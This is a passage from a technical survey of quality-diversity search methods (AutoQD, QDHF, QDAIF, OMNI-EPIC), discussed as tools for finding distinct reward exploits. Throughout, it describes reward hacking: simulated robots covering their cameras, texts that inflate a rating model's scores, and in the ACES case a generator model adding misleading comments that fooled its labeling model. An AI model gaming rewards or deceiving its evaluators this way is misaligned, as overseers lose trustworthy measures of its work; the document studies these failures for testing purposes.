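4. Search for policies that fill a grid on these four axes, with 10 divisions per axis and so 10,000 cells.
5. After 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of the 500 iterations, repeat step 3 with the current archive.

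Step 4 searches with CMA-MAE, which samples network weights from a Gaussian distribution and shifts the distribution toward the samples that improve the archive most. A policy enters a cell if its reward exceeds the cell's threshold, which then moves 1 percent of the way toward that reward. Because the threshold rises so slowly, a policy can replace a better one in the same cell, unlike in MAP-Elites. This is another reason for a tester to log every exploit when it first appears.

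Hedayatian and Nikolaidis support the embedding with a theorem. For n independent samples per policy, D random features and state-action vectors of length d, they show that the squared distance between two embeddings differs from MMD² by 3ε or more with a probability of at most

2e^(−cnε²) + O(ε⁻² · e^(−Dε²/(64(d+2)))) + 6e^(−nε²/8),

where c is a positive constant. Their proof then moves from squared distances to distances with an inequality that points the wrong way. A weaker version still holds, because |a − b|² is at most |a² − b²| for positive a and b, so an error of 3ε in the squared distance allows an error of up to √(3ε) in the distance. The embedding distance therefore does converge to the MMD as n and D grow.

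The bound offers no guarantee at AutoQD's settings. With n = 5, its last term stays above 1 until ε reaches about 1.7, which corresponds to an error of about 5 in a squared MMD that can never exceed 2. In practice, however, AutoQD performed almost as well on a two-legged walking task with two runs per policy as with ten, and it remained competitive with only 10 random features.

### Results on six control tasks

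Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated robots, with three runs per method. The baselines included the same search algorithm with hand-coded axes, which mostly measure the share of time each foot touches the ground. They also included two versions of AURORA, one that encodes the last state of an episode and one that encodes the whole trajectory. Two other baselines train a fixed set of only ten policies.

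The researchers measured variety by counting the filled cells in a grid of hand-coded axes and by computing the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different policies. The score is 1 if all the policies are identical, and equals the number of policies if they have nothing in common. The AURORA columns show the better of its two versions on each measure.

| Robot | Cells: AutoQD | Cells: hand-coded | Cells: AURORA | Vendi: AutoQD | Vendi: hand-coded | Vendi: AURORA |
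|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,046 | 918 | 125 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 238 | 94 | 78 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 12 | 10 | 19 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 1,325 | 464 | 524 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 157 | 91 | 216 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 332 | 89 | 222 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

AutoQD also had the highest total reward across the hand-coded grid on all six tasks, 24 to 98 percent above the next best method. The Vendi score probably favors AutoQD because both use the same kind of embedding, though the score uses a separate and larger set of random features.

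A search on the hand-coded axes surprisingly filled fewer of their cells than AutoQD did, but the search algorithm may be partly responsible, so this comparison is also hard to interpret. On BipedalWalker, the best policy from that search scored only 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD, so the search never found one that walked well. Another algorithm, PGA-ME, used the same axes but improved its policies with gradients, and it filled more cells than AutoQD on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

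AutoQD had trouble with two robots. On HalfCheetah, many of its policies slid along the ground with small, rapid leg movements. AutoQD counted these as diverse, but they were slow, and their average reward was 903, compared with 2,526 for the hand-coded search. On Walker2d, most policies varied the movement of the feet and neglected the upper joints. The researchers suspect that the search found these stable movements early and that the four axes then mainly described variants of them. If sliding were a reward exploit, AutoQD would be splitting one exploit into many behaviors.

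### Learning the grid with VQ-Elites

AutoQD learns its axes but places a regular grid on them. VQ-Elites, the algorithm in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, also learns the cells. It assigns recordings to reference codes, each of which represents one cell. Training moves these codes toward the behaviors that the search has found, so few cells represent behaviors that the robot cannot produce.

In an L-shaped maze, VQ-Elites covered much more of the space than MAP-Elites, whose hand-made grid included places the robot could not reach. VQ-Elites also did better with a robot arm that had restricted joints. In a room without obstacles, where the robot could reach every cell of the hand-made grid, MAP-Elites had the higher total score. The researchers ran each method ten times.

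VQ-Elites still requires the experimenter to choose the recording (a final image for the wheeled robot and joint angles for the arm) and the number of cells (2,000 and 400, respectively). AutoQD avoids the choice of recording by using the simulator's full state. In both algorithms, the data determine which differences between behaviors take up the most space. In VQ-Elites, a rare exploit may not have its own reference code, in which case it shares a cell with the behavior whose code is most similar.

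### What the projection keeps

The full occupancy measure would distinguish any two policies that earn different returns under some reward, but it has too many dimensions for a grid. Karwowski and colleagues show that the occupancy measures of all policies lie in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 300 dimensions. The proxy return depends on one direction in this space and the intended return on another. If policies can vary in all 300 dimensions, they can vary in at least 298 of them without changing either return.

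A tester can't discard those 298 directions, because two exploits with the same proxy and intended returns differ only in those directions. But most of the variation along them comes from details such as posture or route. In Nilsen's tomato world, AutoQD would treat two tampering agents as different if they pushed against different walls, because it includes actions as well as states.

AutoQD keeps four directions, and whether they include an exploit depends on the archive. Suppose each state-action vector has 20 numbers, one of which is a tampering flag that stays at 1 throughout an episode if the agent tampers and at 0 otherwise. AutoQD normalizes the observations, which enlarges a rare flag if it divides each number by its standard deviation. For comparison, suppose that half the policies use one posture and half another, and that posture determines two of the 20 numbers. Hedayatian and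 Nikolaidis set σ² to the number of entries in the vector, here 20. A feature shared by a fraction p of the policies adds a variance of p(1 − p) · MMD² to the embeddings. The last column assumes that tampering agents earn the maximum reward and that the others average a quarter of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

| Feature | Share of policies | Variance with equal weights | Variance weighted by reward |
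|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering flag | 1% | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| Tampering flag | 5% | 0.039 | 0.118 |
| Posture | 50% | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The flag is much more likely to get an axis here than with the unscaled compression that dropped it in the AURORA example. Once 5 percent of the policies tamper and earn high rewards, the flag outranks posture. But if tampering earns no more than doing the task as intended, the weighting doesn't help the flag, and any four independent features like posture would take all four axes. In the only test of the weighting, on Walker2d with eight runs per version, removing it made no significant difference. The policies in that test were ordinary gaits, and none of the AutoQD experiments involved a known reward exploit.

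A brief exploit is also hard to detect. AutoQD uses a discount factor of 0.999, so a single step has a weight of at most 0.001 in the occupancy measure. If an agent triggers a bug once, collects a large bonus, and then continues as before, its occupancy measure hardly changes, so a small MMD does not rule out this kind of narrow spike in reward.

No weighting or extra axis helps if the exploit depends on something outside the recorded state. If the three-state robot's record showed only whether it was docked, cleaning and covering the lens would both give shares of 0.10 and 0.90, so the distance between them would be zero. Their intended returns would still differ by 0.90, because the intended reward would depend on something missing from the record. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that a reward function can, in principle, prohibit every form of tampering, but only if the state captures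 the tampering's effects.

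## Using human and language-model ratings as axes in QDHF and QDAIF

AURORA and AutoQD base their axes on whatever varies most in their data, even if nobody cares about that variation. Two methods from 2023 base them on human or language-model judgments instead. In Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), people compare behaviors, and a program learns axes that reproduce their answers. In Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), a person names an axis in words, and a language model rates each text on it.

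### From similarity judgments to axes

In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built QDHF around one kind of question. A person sees a reference behavior x₁ and two others, x₂ and x₃, and says which of the two is more similar to x₁.

The program describes each behavior by a list of features, then multiplies the features by a set of weights to get a short code z. Each number in the code serves as an axis. If the person picks x₂, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

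L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is the distance between two codes and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once x₃ is farther from the reference than x₂ is by at least m. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, because it pulls similar items together and pushes different ones apart.

Take the robots from the AURORA example, whose recordings contain only a final position and a tampering flag. Suppose that the code is one number, w₁ × position + w₂ × flag, and that m = 0.5. The reference robot is honest and stops at 4 metres. Robot 2 is honest and stops at 4.4 metres, while robot 3 tampers and stops at 4 metres. The person says that robot 2 is more similar to the reference. The table shows two training steps, each of which moves the weights by 0.5 times the slope of the loss:

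| | w₁ (position) | w₂ (flag) | Distance to robot 2 | Distance to robot 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| After one step | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| After two steps | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0 |

Principal component analysis discarded this flag because it varied so little, but here one answer gives it twice the weight of position. If the person watched a video that didn't show the tampering, they would probably pick robot 3, which stopped in the same place as the reference. The initial loss would then be 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, and training would push the flag's weight toward zero.

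The first behaviors in a search are mostly poor, so axes learned from them may not suit later behaviors. QDHF collects new judgments on behaviors from the archive and retrains the weights as the search goes on. In the experiments, Ding and colleagues trained the weights four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the iterations, and collected a quarter of the judgments each time.

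### Comparisons with hand-made and unsupervised axes

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF with MAP-Elites on a simulated arm with ten joints and on a robot in a maze. The hand-designed axes were the final position of the arm's tip in the first task and of the robot in the second. A program, rather than people, answered 1,000 similarity questions for the arm and 200 for the maze by measuring distances on these axes.

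The table shows average coverage as a percentage of a 50 × 50 grid of true positions, counting any behavior. "Whole search" includes everything the search found, and "archive" includes only what remained at the end. The AURORA row shows the best of four versions in each column.

| Axes | Arm: whole search | Arm: archive | Maze: whole search | Maze: archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
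| QDHF, trained once at the start | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| Hand-made | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

Over the whole search, QDHF almost matched the hand-made axes, and retraining clearly helped. The comparison with AURORA is less informative, because the researchers measured coverage on the same axes that they used to simulate the answers, and AURORA had no access to those axes. The result shows that similarity judgments can recover axes that a judge applies consistently.

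In the maze, the final archive covered only about half as many positions as the search had found. The learned axes probably merged positions that the true axes separated.

The researchers also reversed a random share of the simulated answers for the arm. Reversing 5 percent hardly changed the results. Reversing 20 percent lowered coverage over the whole search from 77.3 to 70.6 percent and coverage of the archive from 59.9 to 37.9 percent. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the test does not cover the case where people all overlook the same exploit and make the same mistake every time.

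The third task, which had no hand-made axes, was to generate varied images from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion. DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 image triplets that people had labelled, provided 10,000 judgments. QDHF used these to reduce 512 image features to two axes. For comparison, the researchers generated random images and kept those that best matched the prompt.

In a blind study with 100 prompts and 50 answers per prompt, people chose the QDHF set as more diverse 66.7 percent of the time and the random set 24.8 percent. They also preferred the QDHF images, by 58.4 to 31.9 percent. The method did poorly on a prompt for cityscapes, producing day and night scenes but little other variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim did not generalize well to such pictures. An automatic judge trained on ordinary behavior could fail on unusual exploits for the same reason.

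### Two answers per question in DivHF

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, describe a similar method, DivHF, which they first released eight days before QDHF. A person looks at three behaviors and names both the most similar pair and the most different pair. If (x₁, x₂) is the most similar pair and (x₁, x₃) the most different, the program maximizes

P = exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)),

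where s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the similarities between the codes and λ controls how sharply P responds to a difference. Training by QDHF's loss stops once the margin is met, whereas this one continues to reward a wider gap.

The researchers tested DivHF on four simulated robots. Their hand-made axes were the share of time each foot spends on the ground, as in Cully and colleagues' work on the six-legged robot. A program again simulated the judge and answered 25,000 questions per robot. A neural network then learned to turn the full record of a run into a code.

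On new triples, DivHF identified both pairs correctly 31 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the robot. The same network trained with QDHF's loss scored 31 to 61 percent, and an autoencoder trained without judgments scored 17 to 37 percent. Guessing would be right 17 percent of the time, because three pairs can be ranked in six ways.

Averaged over the four robots, MAP-Elites' total score across all filled cells was about 2.5 times higher with the real foot-contact axes than with the learned axes. More accurate learned axes did not always produce better archives. On the HalfCheetah robot, the most accurate version, at 56 percent, had a total of about 853,000, while a simpler version with 35 percent accuracy reached 1.37 million. Ding and colleagues suggest using accuracy on held-out judgments to decide whether there are enough judgments, but the HalfCheetah result makes accuracy a rough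 guide at best.

Wang and colleagues list the large number of questions as a limitation. At ten seconds per answer, 25,000 answers would take a person about 69 hours. QDHF needed far fewer answers, but its features for the arm and maze already described the geometry of the task, so it only had to find the right weights. No person judged a robot's behavior in either study.

### A named axis in QDAIF

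Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, wanted MAP-Elites to search through creative writing, where no sensor measures qualities such as mood or genre. Their simplest task was to produce short opinions about eating vegetables that varied from negative to positive. It works as follows:

1. A person writes three opinions to start from, one in favor, one against and one neutral.
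2. The program puts three existing texts into a prompt, each after the words "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". A language model with 13 billion parameters continues the pattern with a new text. This is the mutation step.
3. A second model, with 70 billion parameters, receives the new text and an instruction to label its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The program reads off how probable each answer was and converts this into a rating between 0 and 1, which selects the cell.
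4. The same model answers "yes" or "no" to a second prompt, which asks whether the text is about the topic. The probability of "yes" provides the quality score.
5. MAP-Elites updates the archive as usual, and the program returns to step 2.

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 and "negative" a probability of 0.02. If the rating is the probability of "positive" divided by the sum of the two, it is 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978. Using the probabilities gives a graded rating even though the model can answer with only one of two words.

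The axis has 20 cells of unequal width. The two in the middle run from 0.20 to 0.50 and from 0.50 to 0.80, while the last runs from 0.995 to 1. Opinions rated 0.991 and 0.996 therefore fall in different cells, even though opinions rated 0.55 and 0.75 share one. Bradley and colleagues chose these widths after reading the texts, because equal steps in the rating did not correspond to equal changes in meaning. Whoever names the axis therefore also has to choose the cell boundaries.

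For short stories about a spy and a politician, the axes were genre (romance or horror) and ending (happy or tragic). The researchers used each axis alone, then both together in a grid of 100 cells. The quality prompt specified a good plot and flow as well as the right topic.

### Results in opinions, stories and poems

The researchers compared QDAIF with four simpler methods, using five runs of each. Two of the methods always prompted the model with the original three examples, one in a fixed order and the other in a shuffled order. The third drew its examples from everything generated so far, and the fourth from the 100 texts with the highest quality scores. Based on the rating model's scores, QDAIF had a significantly higher total quality across the cells in every opinion and story task.

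Human readers saw a much smaller advantage. Six co-authors and colleagues judged five texts from one run of each method in each task, without knowing which method produced them. Two readers rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one end of the axis or to a neutral category. The human quality-diversity score is the sum of the average ratings for the categories the readers recognized, scaled to a maximum of 1.

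| Method | Human quality-diversity score | Average quality | Agreement with the rating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Shuffled examples | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Best 100 texts | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| All texts so far | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |

QDAIF and the fixed examples were practically equal overall. The fixed examples had a perfect score of 1 for opinions, compared with 0.617 for QDAIF, but QDAIF did better on both story tasks. Fifteen texts per method are too few for a firm ranking, but the difference was clearly larger in the rating model's ratings than in people's.

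Across the study, the rating model agreed with an individual reader's category 73 percent of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent excluding texts they called neutral. The ratings were therefore reliable for clear cases and much less so for borderline ones.

For poetry, QDAIF used GPT-4 to write the poems and to judge them. GPT-4 assigned each poem one of five genres and one of five tones, giving 25 cells, and rated its quality from 1 to 10. In each mutation step, it rewrote an existing poem in a different genre and tone. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a total score of 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for independent requests for poems and 99 for repeated rewrites of a single poem.

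However, this version failed to fill some cells, including ones for limericks. When the researchers told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, QDAIF filled those cells, but it scored no better than asking for a poem of each kind. So if a tester can already list the cells, direct requests may work as well as a search. The search is more useful when the categories are hard to produce on request.

The axes can also miss variety that the search finds. In a programming experiment, GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to a sorting problem through independent requests and another 100 through QDAIF. The axes were the type of efficiency and how hard the code was to read. Both methods filled six of nine cells, but 95 of the solutions from independent requests used bubble sort, compared with 47 from QDAIF, which also produced insertion, quick, selection and merge sorts. Coverage did not show this difference because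 no axis recorded the algorithm. The added variety may have come from the mutation prompt, which asked for a different approach from the previous solution, rather than from the archive.

### Texts that satisfied the rating model but not people

QDAIF's quality score is a proxy reward, and the search sometimes exploited it. People's ratings generally rose with the model's score, but the relationship disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect the search found wording that made the model very confident without improving the text.

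The clearest case comes from opinion runs that started without the three hand-written examples. In one such run, every text that readers saw repeated phrases like "Here is a random opinion piece", which came from the mutation prompt. Readers gave these texts an average of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when the run started from hand-written examples. Yet the rating model gave the two kinds of run similar total scores. The quality prompt for opinions covered only the topic, so a repetitive text about vegetables could still score well.

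A different mutation step, which replaced only one of the three examples at a time, avoided this problem and raised the readers' average rating to 4.3, still without hand-written examples. The repeated phrases therefore depended on both how the search produced new texts and how the model rated them.

Replacing the rating model with a text embedding worsened the results. The quality score was then the similarity between a text's embedding and that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase. Readers rated them 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for QDAIF under otherwise equal conditions.

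### What later work changed

Both methods require someone to supply a useful comparison or axis, and later work has mostly changed who or what supplies it. In *Evolve to Inspire*, Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) first tried QDAIF on images, using a model that reads both text and images as the judge. The judge did not reliably place images on the grid or consistently recognize new ones, so they switched to novelty search on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They kept a language model only to rewrite the image prompts.

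Their method, WANDER, had an average Vendi score of 3.60, compared with 1.80 for QDAIF. It still scored 2.61 without the special rewriting instructions it normally uses. The score measures variety by the similarity of image embeddings, which probably favors a search that maximizes distance between embeddings. But WANDER also led on a separate measure of visual difference, by 0.80 to 0.51.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) instead changes the mutation step, evolving embeddings that serve as prompts rather than rewriting texts. It reports a coverage of 0.41 on code generation, compared with 0.28 for QDAIF.

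*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to infer the behavior descriptor, score and success condition for a robot task, so a person doesn't have to think of each axis. The evaluation compares the results with expert-written versions and measures coverage on hand-made axes, but this coverage measure captures only variety that an expert had already thought of. Another option is to drop the axes and ask a language model directly whether a behavior is new.

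### Using the two methods on reward exploits

None of these studies tried to separate known reward exploits, so their usefulness here depends on what human and language-model judgments can each express. A named axis can describe something that no sensor records, such as how openly an agent deceives its grading program. An agent that deletes a failing test and one that writes a misleading comment might both get the maximum score and change the same number of lines, but a language model could rate them differently on this axis.

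But someone has to think of deception before it can be an axis. Bradley and colleagues noticed a similar limit when their axis for stories was whether the hero was the spy or the politician. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, because the axis did not measure that.

A tester can add an axis during a search. Bradley and colleagues started some story searches with only genre or only ending as an axis, then added the other halfway through. The final results came close to those of a search that used both from the start. A tester who finds an unexpected exploit could likewise add an axis for it and keep the existing archive. Bradley and colleagues also propose asking a language model to suggest new axes, but they chose both axes in their experiment beforehand.

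For the cleaning robot, a tester could give a language model a log of each run and ask how directly the robot interferes with its own camera. The rating would separate covering the lens from facing the wall, which share a cell when the axes are distance and items in the bin. The tester would need another axis, such as how much of the dirt the robot itself had spilled, to separate real cleaning from tipping out the bin.

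Rating errors can split one exploit across several categories. Suppose a search produces 40 runs of the same exploit and the model has a 95 percent chance of categorizing each run correctly, which matches the best agreement in the study of texts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one run lands in the wrong category is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. MAP-Elites makes this worse because a misrated run that reaches an empty cell has no competitor and stays there. A tester should rate the entries in the final archive again before counting them, preferably with a different model.

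Errors can also hide an exploit if the proxy reward comes from a language-model judge. An answer that deceives the judge may also deceive the rating model, which would then place it among the honest answers on an axis meant to measure deception. Bradley and colleagues suggest combining several models, hoping that they make different mistakes. A tester could also give the rating model evidence that the judge lacks, such as a log of the agent's actions.

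Testers making similarity judgments don't have to name the difference between two runs. They may see that the runs work differently before they can say how, and QDHF can use that judgment immediately. But QDHF can use a difference only if people can see it and the program's features capture it.

The choice of triples also matters. Suppose two exploits each make up 1 percent of the archive and the program draws three behaviors at random. Only about 0.06 percent of triples would contain both exploits, so 1,000 judgments would include fewer than one such triple on average. If the tester drew only from behaviors that had failed an independent check, and those behaviors were split equally between the two exploits, 75 percent of triples would contain both.

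For the cleaning robot, a tester could watch videos from a ceiling camera that shows the lens. If asked whether facing the wall or sweeping dirt under the rug is more similar to covering the lens, the tester will probably choose facing the wall, which pulls the two standstill exploits together. To push them apart, the tester needs a triple with two robots that cover their lenses and one that faces the wall.

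## Asking a language model what is new and interesting in OMNI-EPIC

QDAIF needs a person to name each axis, and QDHF needs many judgments of similarity. A search can avoid both requirements by keeping a list of what it has found and asking a language model whether the next item is new and interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tried this with lists of tasks for a simulated agent to learn, and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, extended the approach in 2024. Both systems have to decide when two tasks differ enough to count separately, although neither looks for reward exploits.

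### Boring tasks in OMNI

An agent meant to keep learning new skills needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. One way to choose them is by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task. Zhang and colleagues point out a case of splitting, where an agent that chooses tasks this way could rearrange silverware forever because every slightly different arrangement is a new task it can learn.

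OMNI argues that formulas for novelty don't capture what is interesting, because an agent can satisfy a formula with many solutions that differ only on the surface. Language models offer an alternative because their training text includes a lot of writing about what people find interesting or boring. OMNI's prompt asks the model to help the agent learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The prompt also describes the environment, gives examples of good choices and lists the tasks the agent already does well. The model then labels other tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

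One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. The boring tasks repeated the interesting ones with different numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. If the interesting and boring tasks all had equal learning progress and the difficult ones had none, the boring tasks would take up 86 percent of the agent's training. If the language model labeled every task correctly, their share would fall to 0.6 percent. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone in Crafter and two other environments.

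But numerical repeats are easy to recognize as duplicates, and the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The low weight on boring tasks also means that an interesting task almost disappears from training if the model labels it as boring.

### The OMNI-EPIC loop

In Crafter, OMNI chose from a fixed list of tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the tasks as well, as programs for a physics simulator. The archive stores each task as an English description and its code. It starts with three tasks, and then the loop runs as follows:

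1. The program picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, five that the robot learned and five that it failed. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two tasks' descriptions and code.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads the retrieved tasks and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the code for the simulated world, the reward function, the conditions for ending an episode, and a function that checks for success. If the code produces an error, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
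4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive, writes out its reasoning, and answers yes or no to whether the new task is interesting. If the answer is no, the program discards the task.
5. A simulated robot with six possible actions trains on the task for two million steps. It starts from the policy for the most similar task it has already learned.
6. The success function checks whether the robot completed the task. If it did, the task enters the archive as learned. If it did not, a language model revises the task and the robot tries again. A task that the robot still cannot learn enters the archive as failed.

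The archive has no cells and no size limit, so a new task never replaces an old one. Once a new task's code runs without errors, only the judge's answer in step 4 can keep a near copy out of the archive.

### Results with and without the judge

Training on one task took about an hour on two graphics processors, so Faldor and colleagues did their longest run without training and assumed that the robot would learn every task. Over 200 iterations, the run produced tasks that included ball games, deliveries, moving platforms and cleaning up a construction site. In one group of tasks, the robot had to fetch objects and bring them back, but the setting, the number of objects and the time limit varied. These variations may be useful for training a robot, but a tester counting kinds of task might count the whole group as one.

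OMNI-EPIC compared its full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive. The other had no judge, and its prompt for new tasks no longer asked for interesting ones. The paper measured diversity by embedding every task, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and counting the filled cells in a 50 × 50 grid. Over three runs per version, the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version (p < 0.05, Mann–Whitney test).

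The significance claim is weaker than it looks. Three runs of one version and three of another can be ranked in only 20 ways, so an exact one-sided test with one value per run cannot give p below 0.05, even if the full system scored higher in every comparison. The grid also depends on the same embedding model that retrieves similar tasks during the search, so it is not an independent measure of diversity. The researchers removed the judge and the request for interesting tasks together, so the comparison cannot show how much the judge contributed.

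A second measure counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot eventually learned, and that a language model judged interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The full system scored significantly higher over five training runs per version. This measure favors a system whose tasks have already passed a similar judge, but the full system also scored higher when the researchers left out the interestingness condition.

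The judge may have had little effect on which tasks the robot trained on. In one training run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, while the judge rejected only one. Perhaps the generator rarely proposed dull tasks, or the judge was too lenient.

In Faldor and colleagues' study, fifty people watched videos of the robot and agreed with the automatic success function 72.7 percent of the time. They judged only whether the robot had completed its task, so the figure is not evidence about judgments of novelty. There is reason for caution about those judgments, because the language-model judge in Inch and colleagues' 2025 image search did not consistently recognize new images.

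A test of the judge would need to include deliberate duplicates. In the training run with one rejection, a rule that accepted everything would have agreed with GPT-4o in all but one case, so a judge could show high agreement on a typical sample of tasks even if it could not spot repeats at all. A tester could add reworded copies of known exploits, along with exploits that look alike but need different repairs, then compare the model's answers with those of people who know how each exploit works.

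### Choices that replace the axes

Without the axes, some differences between tasks still have to be weighted more than others. Part of that weighting comes from the embedding model, which determines which earlier tasks the language models receive. Retrieval made a large difference in Faldor and colleagues' additional experiments. When the generator received randomly chosen tasks instead of the most similar ones, the robot learned only five tasks, compared with 16 in the original run. When the generator received no failed tasks, it proposed tasks similar to those that had failed, and the robot learned seven. These are single runs, so the exact numbers mean little.

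The judge is also shown only the ten nearest tasks, so it cannot detect a repeat if the original ranks eleventh. Suppose a search for exploits has found four real ones and then proposes 100 reworded copies of them. If the original is among the ten neighbors 90 percent of the time, and the judge detects the copy in 90 percent of those cases, it will catch 81 copies on average. The other 19 will enter the archive, which will seem to contain 23 exploits. The judge also runs at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers nearly the same each time, so asking it again about the same text is unlikely to correct an error.

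The wording of the prompt sets the standard for novelty. GPT-4o may accept a task if it meets any one of five criteria:

- it is novel compared with the old tasks
- it is creative or surprising
- it is fun or engaging to watch
- it is not too easy for the robot
- it is useful according to humans

A near copy fails the first criterion but can pass by meeting another. If it had an independent 30 percent chance of meeting each of the other four, it would pass 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent of the time. The generator's prompt was just as influential. In one run without the instruction to propose tasks the robot could learn, the robot learned none of the proposed tasks.

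Finally, there is the choice of what evidence to give the judge. In OMNI-EPIC, the judge receives the task description and code before training starts, so it has no record of what the robot does. In one of the published tasks, the robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall, but the success function returns true if the robot touches any part of the wall. A robot could drive around the box, bump into the wall and pass, and the reward function would give it the 10 points meant for the jump. The judge might correctly classify the task as new without detecting this exploit.

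Faldor and colleagues argue that a success function is less vulnerable to reward hacking than a reward function, because the robot does not train on it. That removes the direct incentive to exploit the success function, but in the wall task both functions have the same flaw. They also tried giving snapshots of the robot's behavior to models that read images, and found the models of the time too inaccurate to judge success. Newer models may do better.

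### An archive of exploits

A tester could adapt this loop to reward exploits, but would have to change most of its parts:

| Part of the loop | OMNI-EPIC | A search for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Archive entry | A task's description and code | An exploit's description, code and run log |
| Reward function | New for each task | The same one throughout |
| Request to the generator | An interesting task the robot can learn | A new way to score well without doing the task |
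| Question for the judge | Is this task interesting? | Does this exploit use a different mechanism? |
| Time of the judgment | Before training | After the run |
| Final check | The robot completed the task | The proxy reward is high and the intended objective is unmet |
| Rejected entries | Discarded | Kept in a log |

The judgment moves to the end because a planned exploit may work differently from its description, or not at all. OMNI-EPIC judges tasks before training to avoid spending an hour on each dull one. If runs take a lot of time or compute, a tester could use the judge twice, before the run to remove obvious repeats and again when the log is available. Rejected entries are worth keeping in case the judge wrongly merged a new exploit with an old one.

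The table's question about mechanisms is stricter than a question about interest. Suppose the cleaning robot's archive already includes covering the lens with a cloth. A robot that covers its lens with tape and then wanders around the room might pass as creative or fun to watch, but it uses the same mechanism. Facing the wall is harder to classify. It keeps dirt out of the camera's view, as covering the lens does, so a judge could reasonably call the two the same, but a sensor that detects a covered lens wouldn't stop a robot from facing the wall. The prompt has to specify how finely to distinguish mechanisms, as cell width does in a grid.

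The order of discovery can also change the count. A judge might consider a robot pressing its lens against the wall a variant of both covering the lens and facing the wall, yet consider those two different from each other. If pressing the lens against the wall comes first, the judge rejects the other two and the archive holds one exploit. If covering the lens comes first, the archive ends up with two. The boundaries of a fixed grid don't depend on the order of discovery. A tester could reduce the problem by comparing every pair of logged exploits after the search, including the rejected ones.

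### Searches that fool their judges

A search can exploit the model that judges novelty. Dharna and colleagues make this argument about learned evaluators in general. Optimization keeps whatever the evaluator rates highly, including output it rates highly by mistake. The pressure to exploit the judge is fairly weak in OMNI-EPIC, because the generator is not trained to get the judge's approval. But accepted tasks become examples for later prompts, so a phrase that helps a dull task get accepted could spread. The generator also writes the description that the judge reads.

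The closest documented case comes from ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that generates varied programming puzzles. As Dharna and colleagues recount, one language model wrote each puzzle and its solution, and another read the code and labelled which of ten programming skills it required. The labels determined the puzzle's place in a MAP-Elites archive. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to say that the code needed advanced skills, even when it was a simple, unrelated script. The second model copied these skills into its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so the search appeared to have found a wide variety of puzzles.

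The labels in ACES are ratings on named axes, but misleading comments could also fool a judge that is asked directly about novelty. For example, an exploit might come with a comment calling it a previously unknown attack. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this problem in ACES by showing the labeler only the solution code, without the comments. A tester could likewise show the judge only a record of the agent's actions, logged by the environment so that the agent cannot edit it. The judge would then have to work out the exploit's mechanism without an explanation, so it might miss some real differences.

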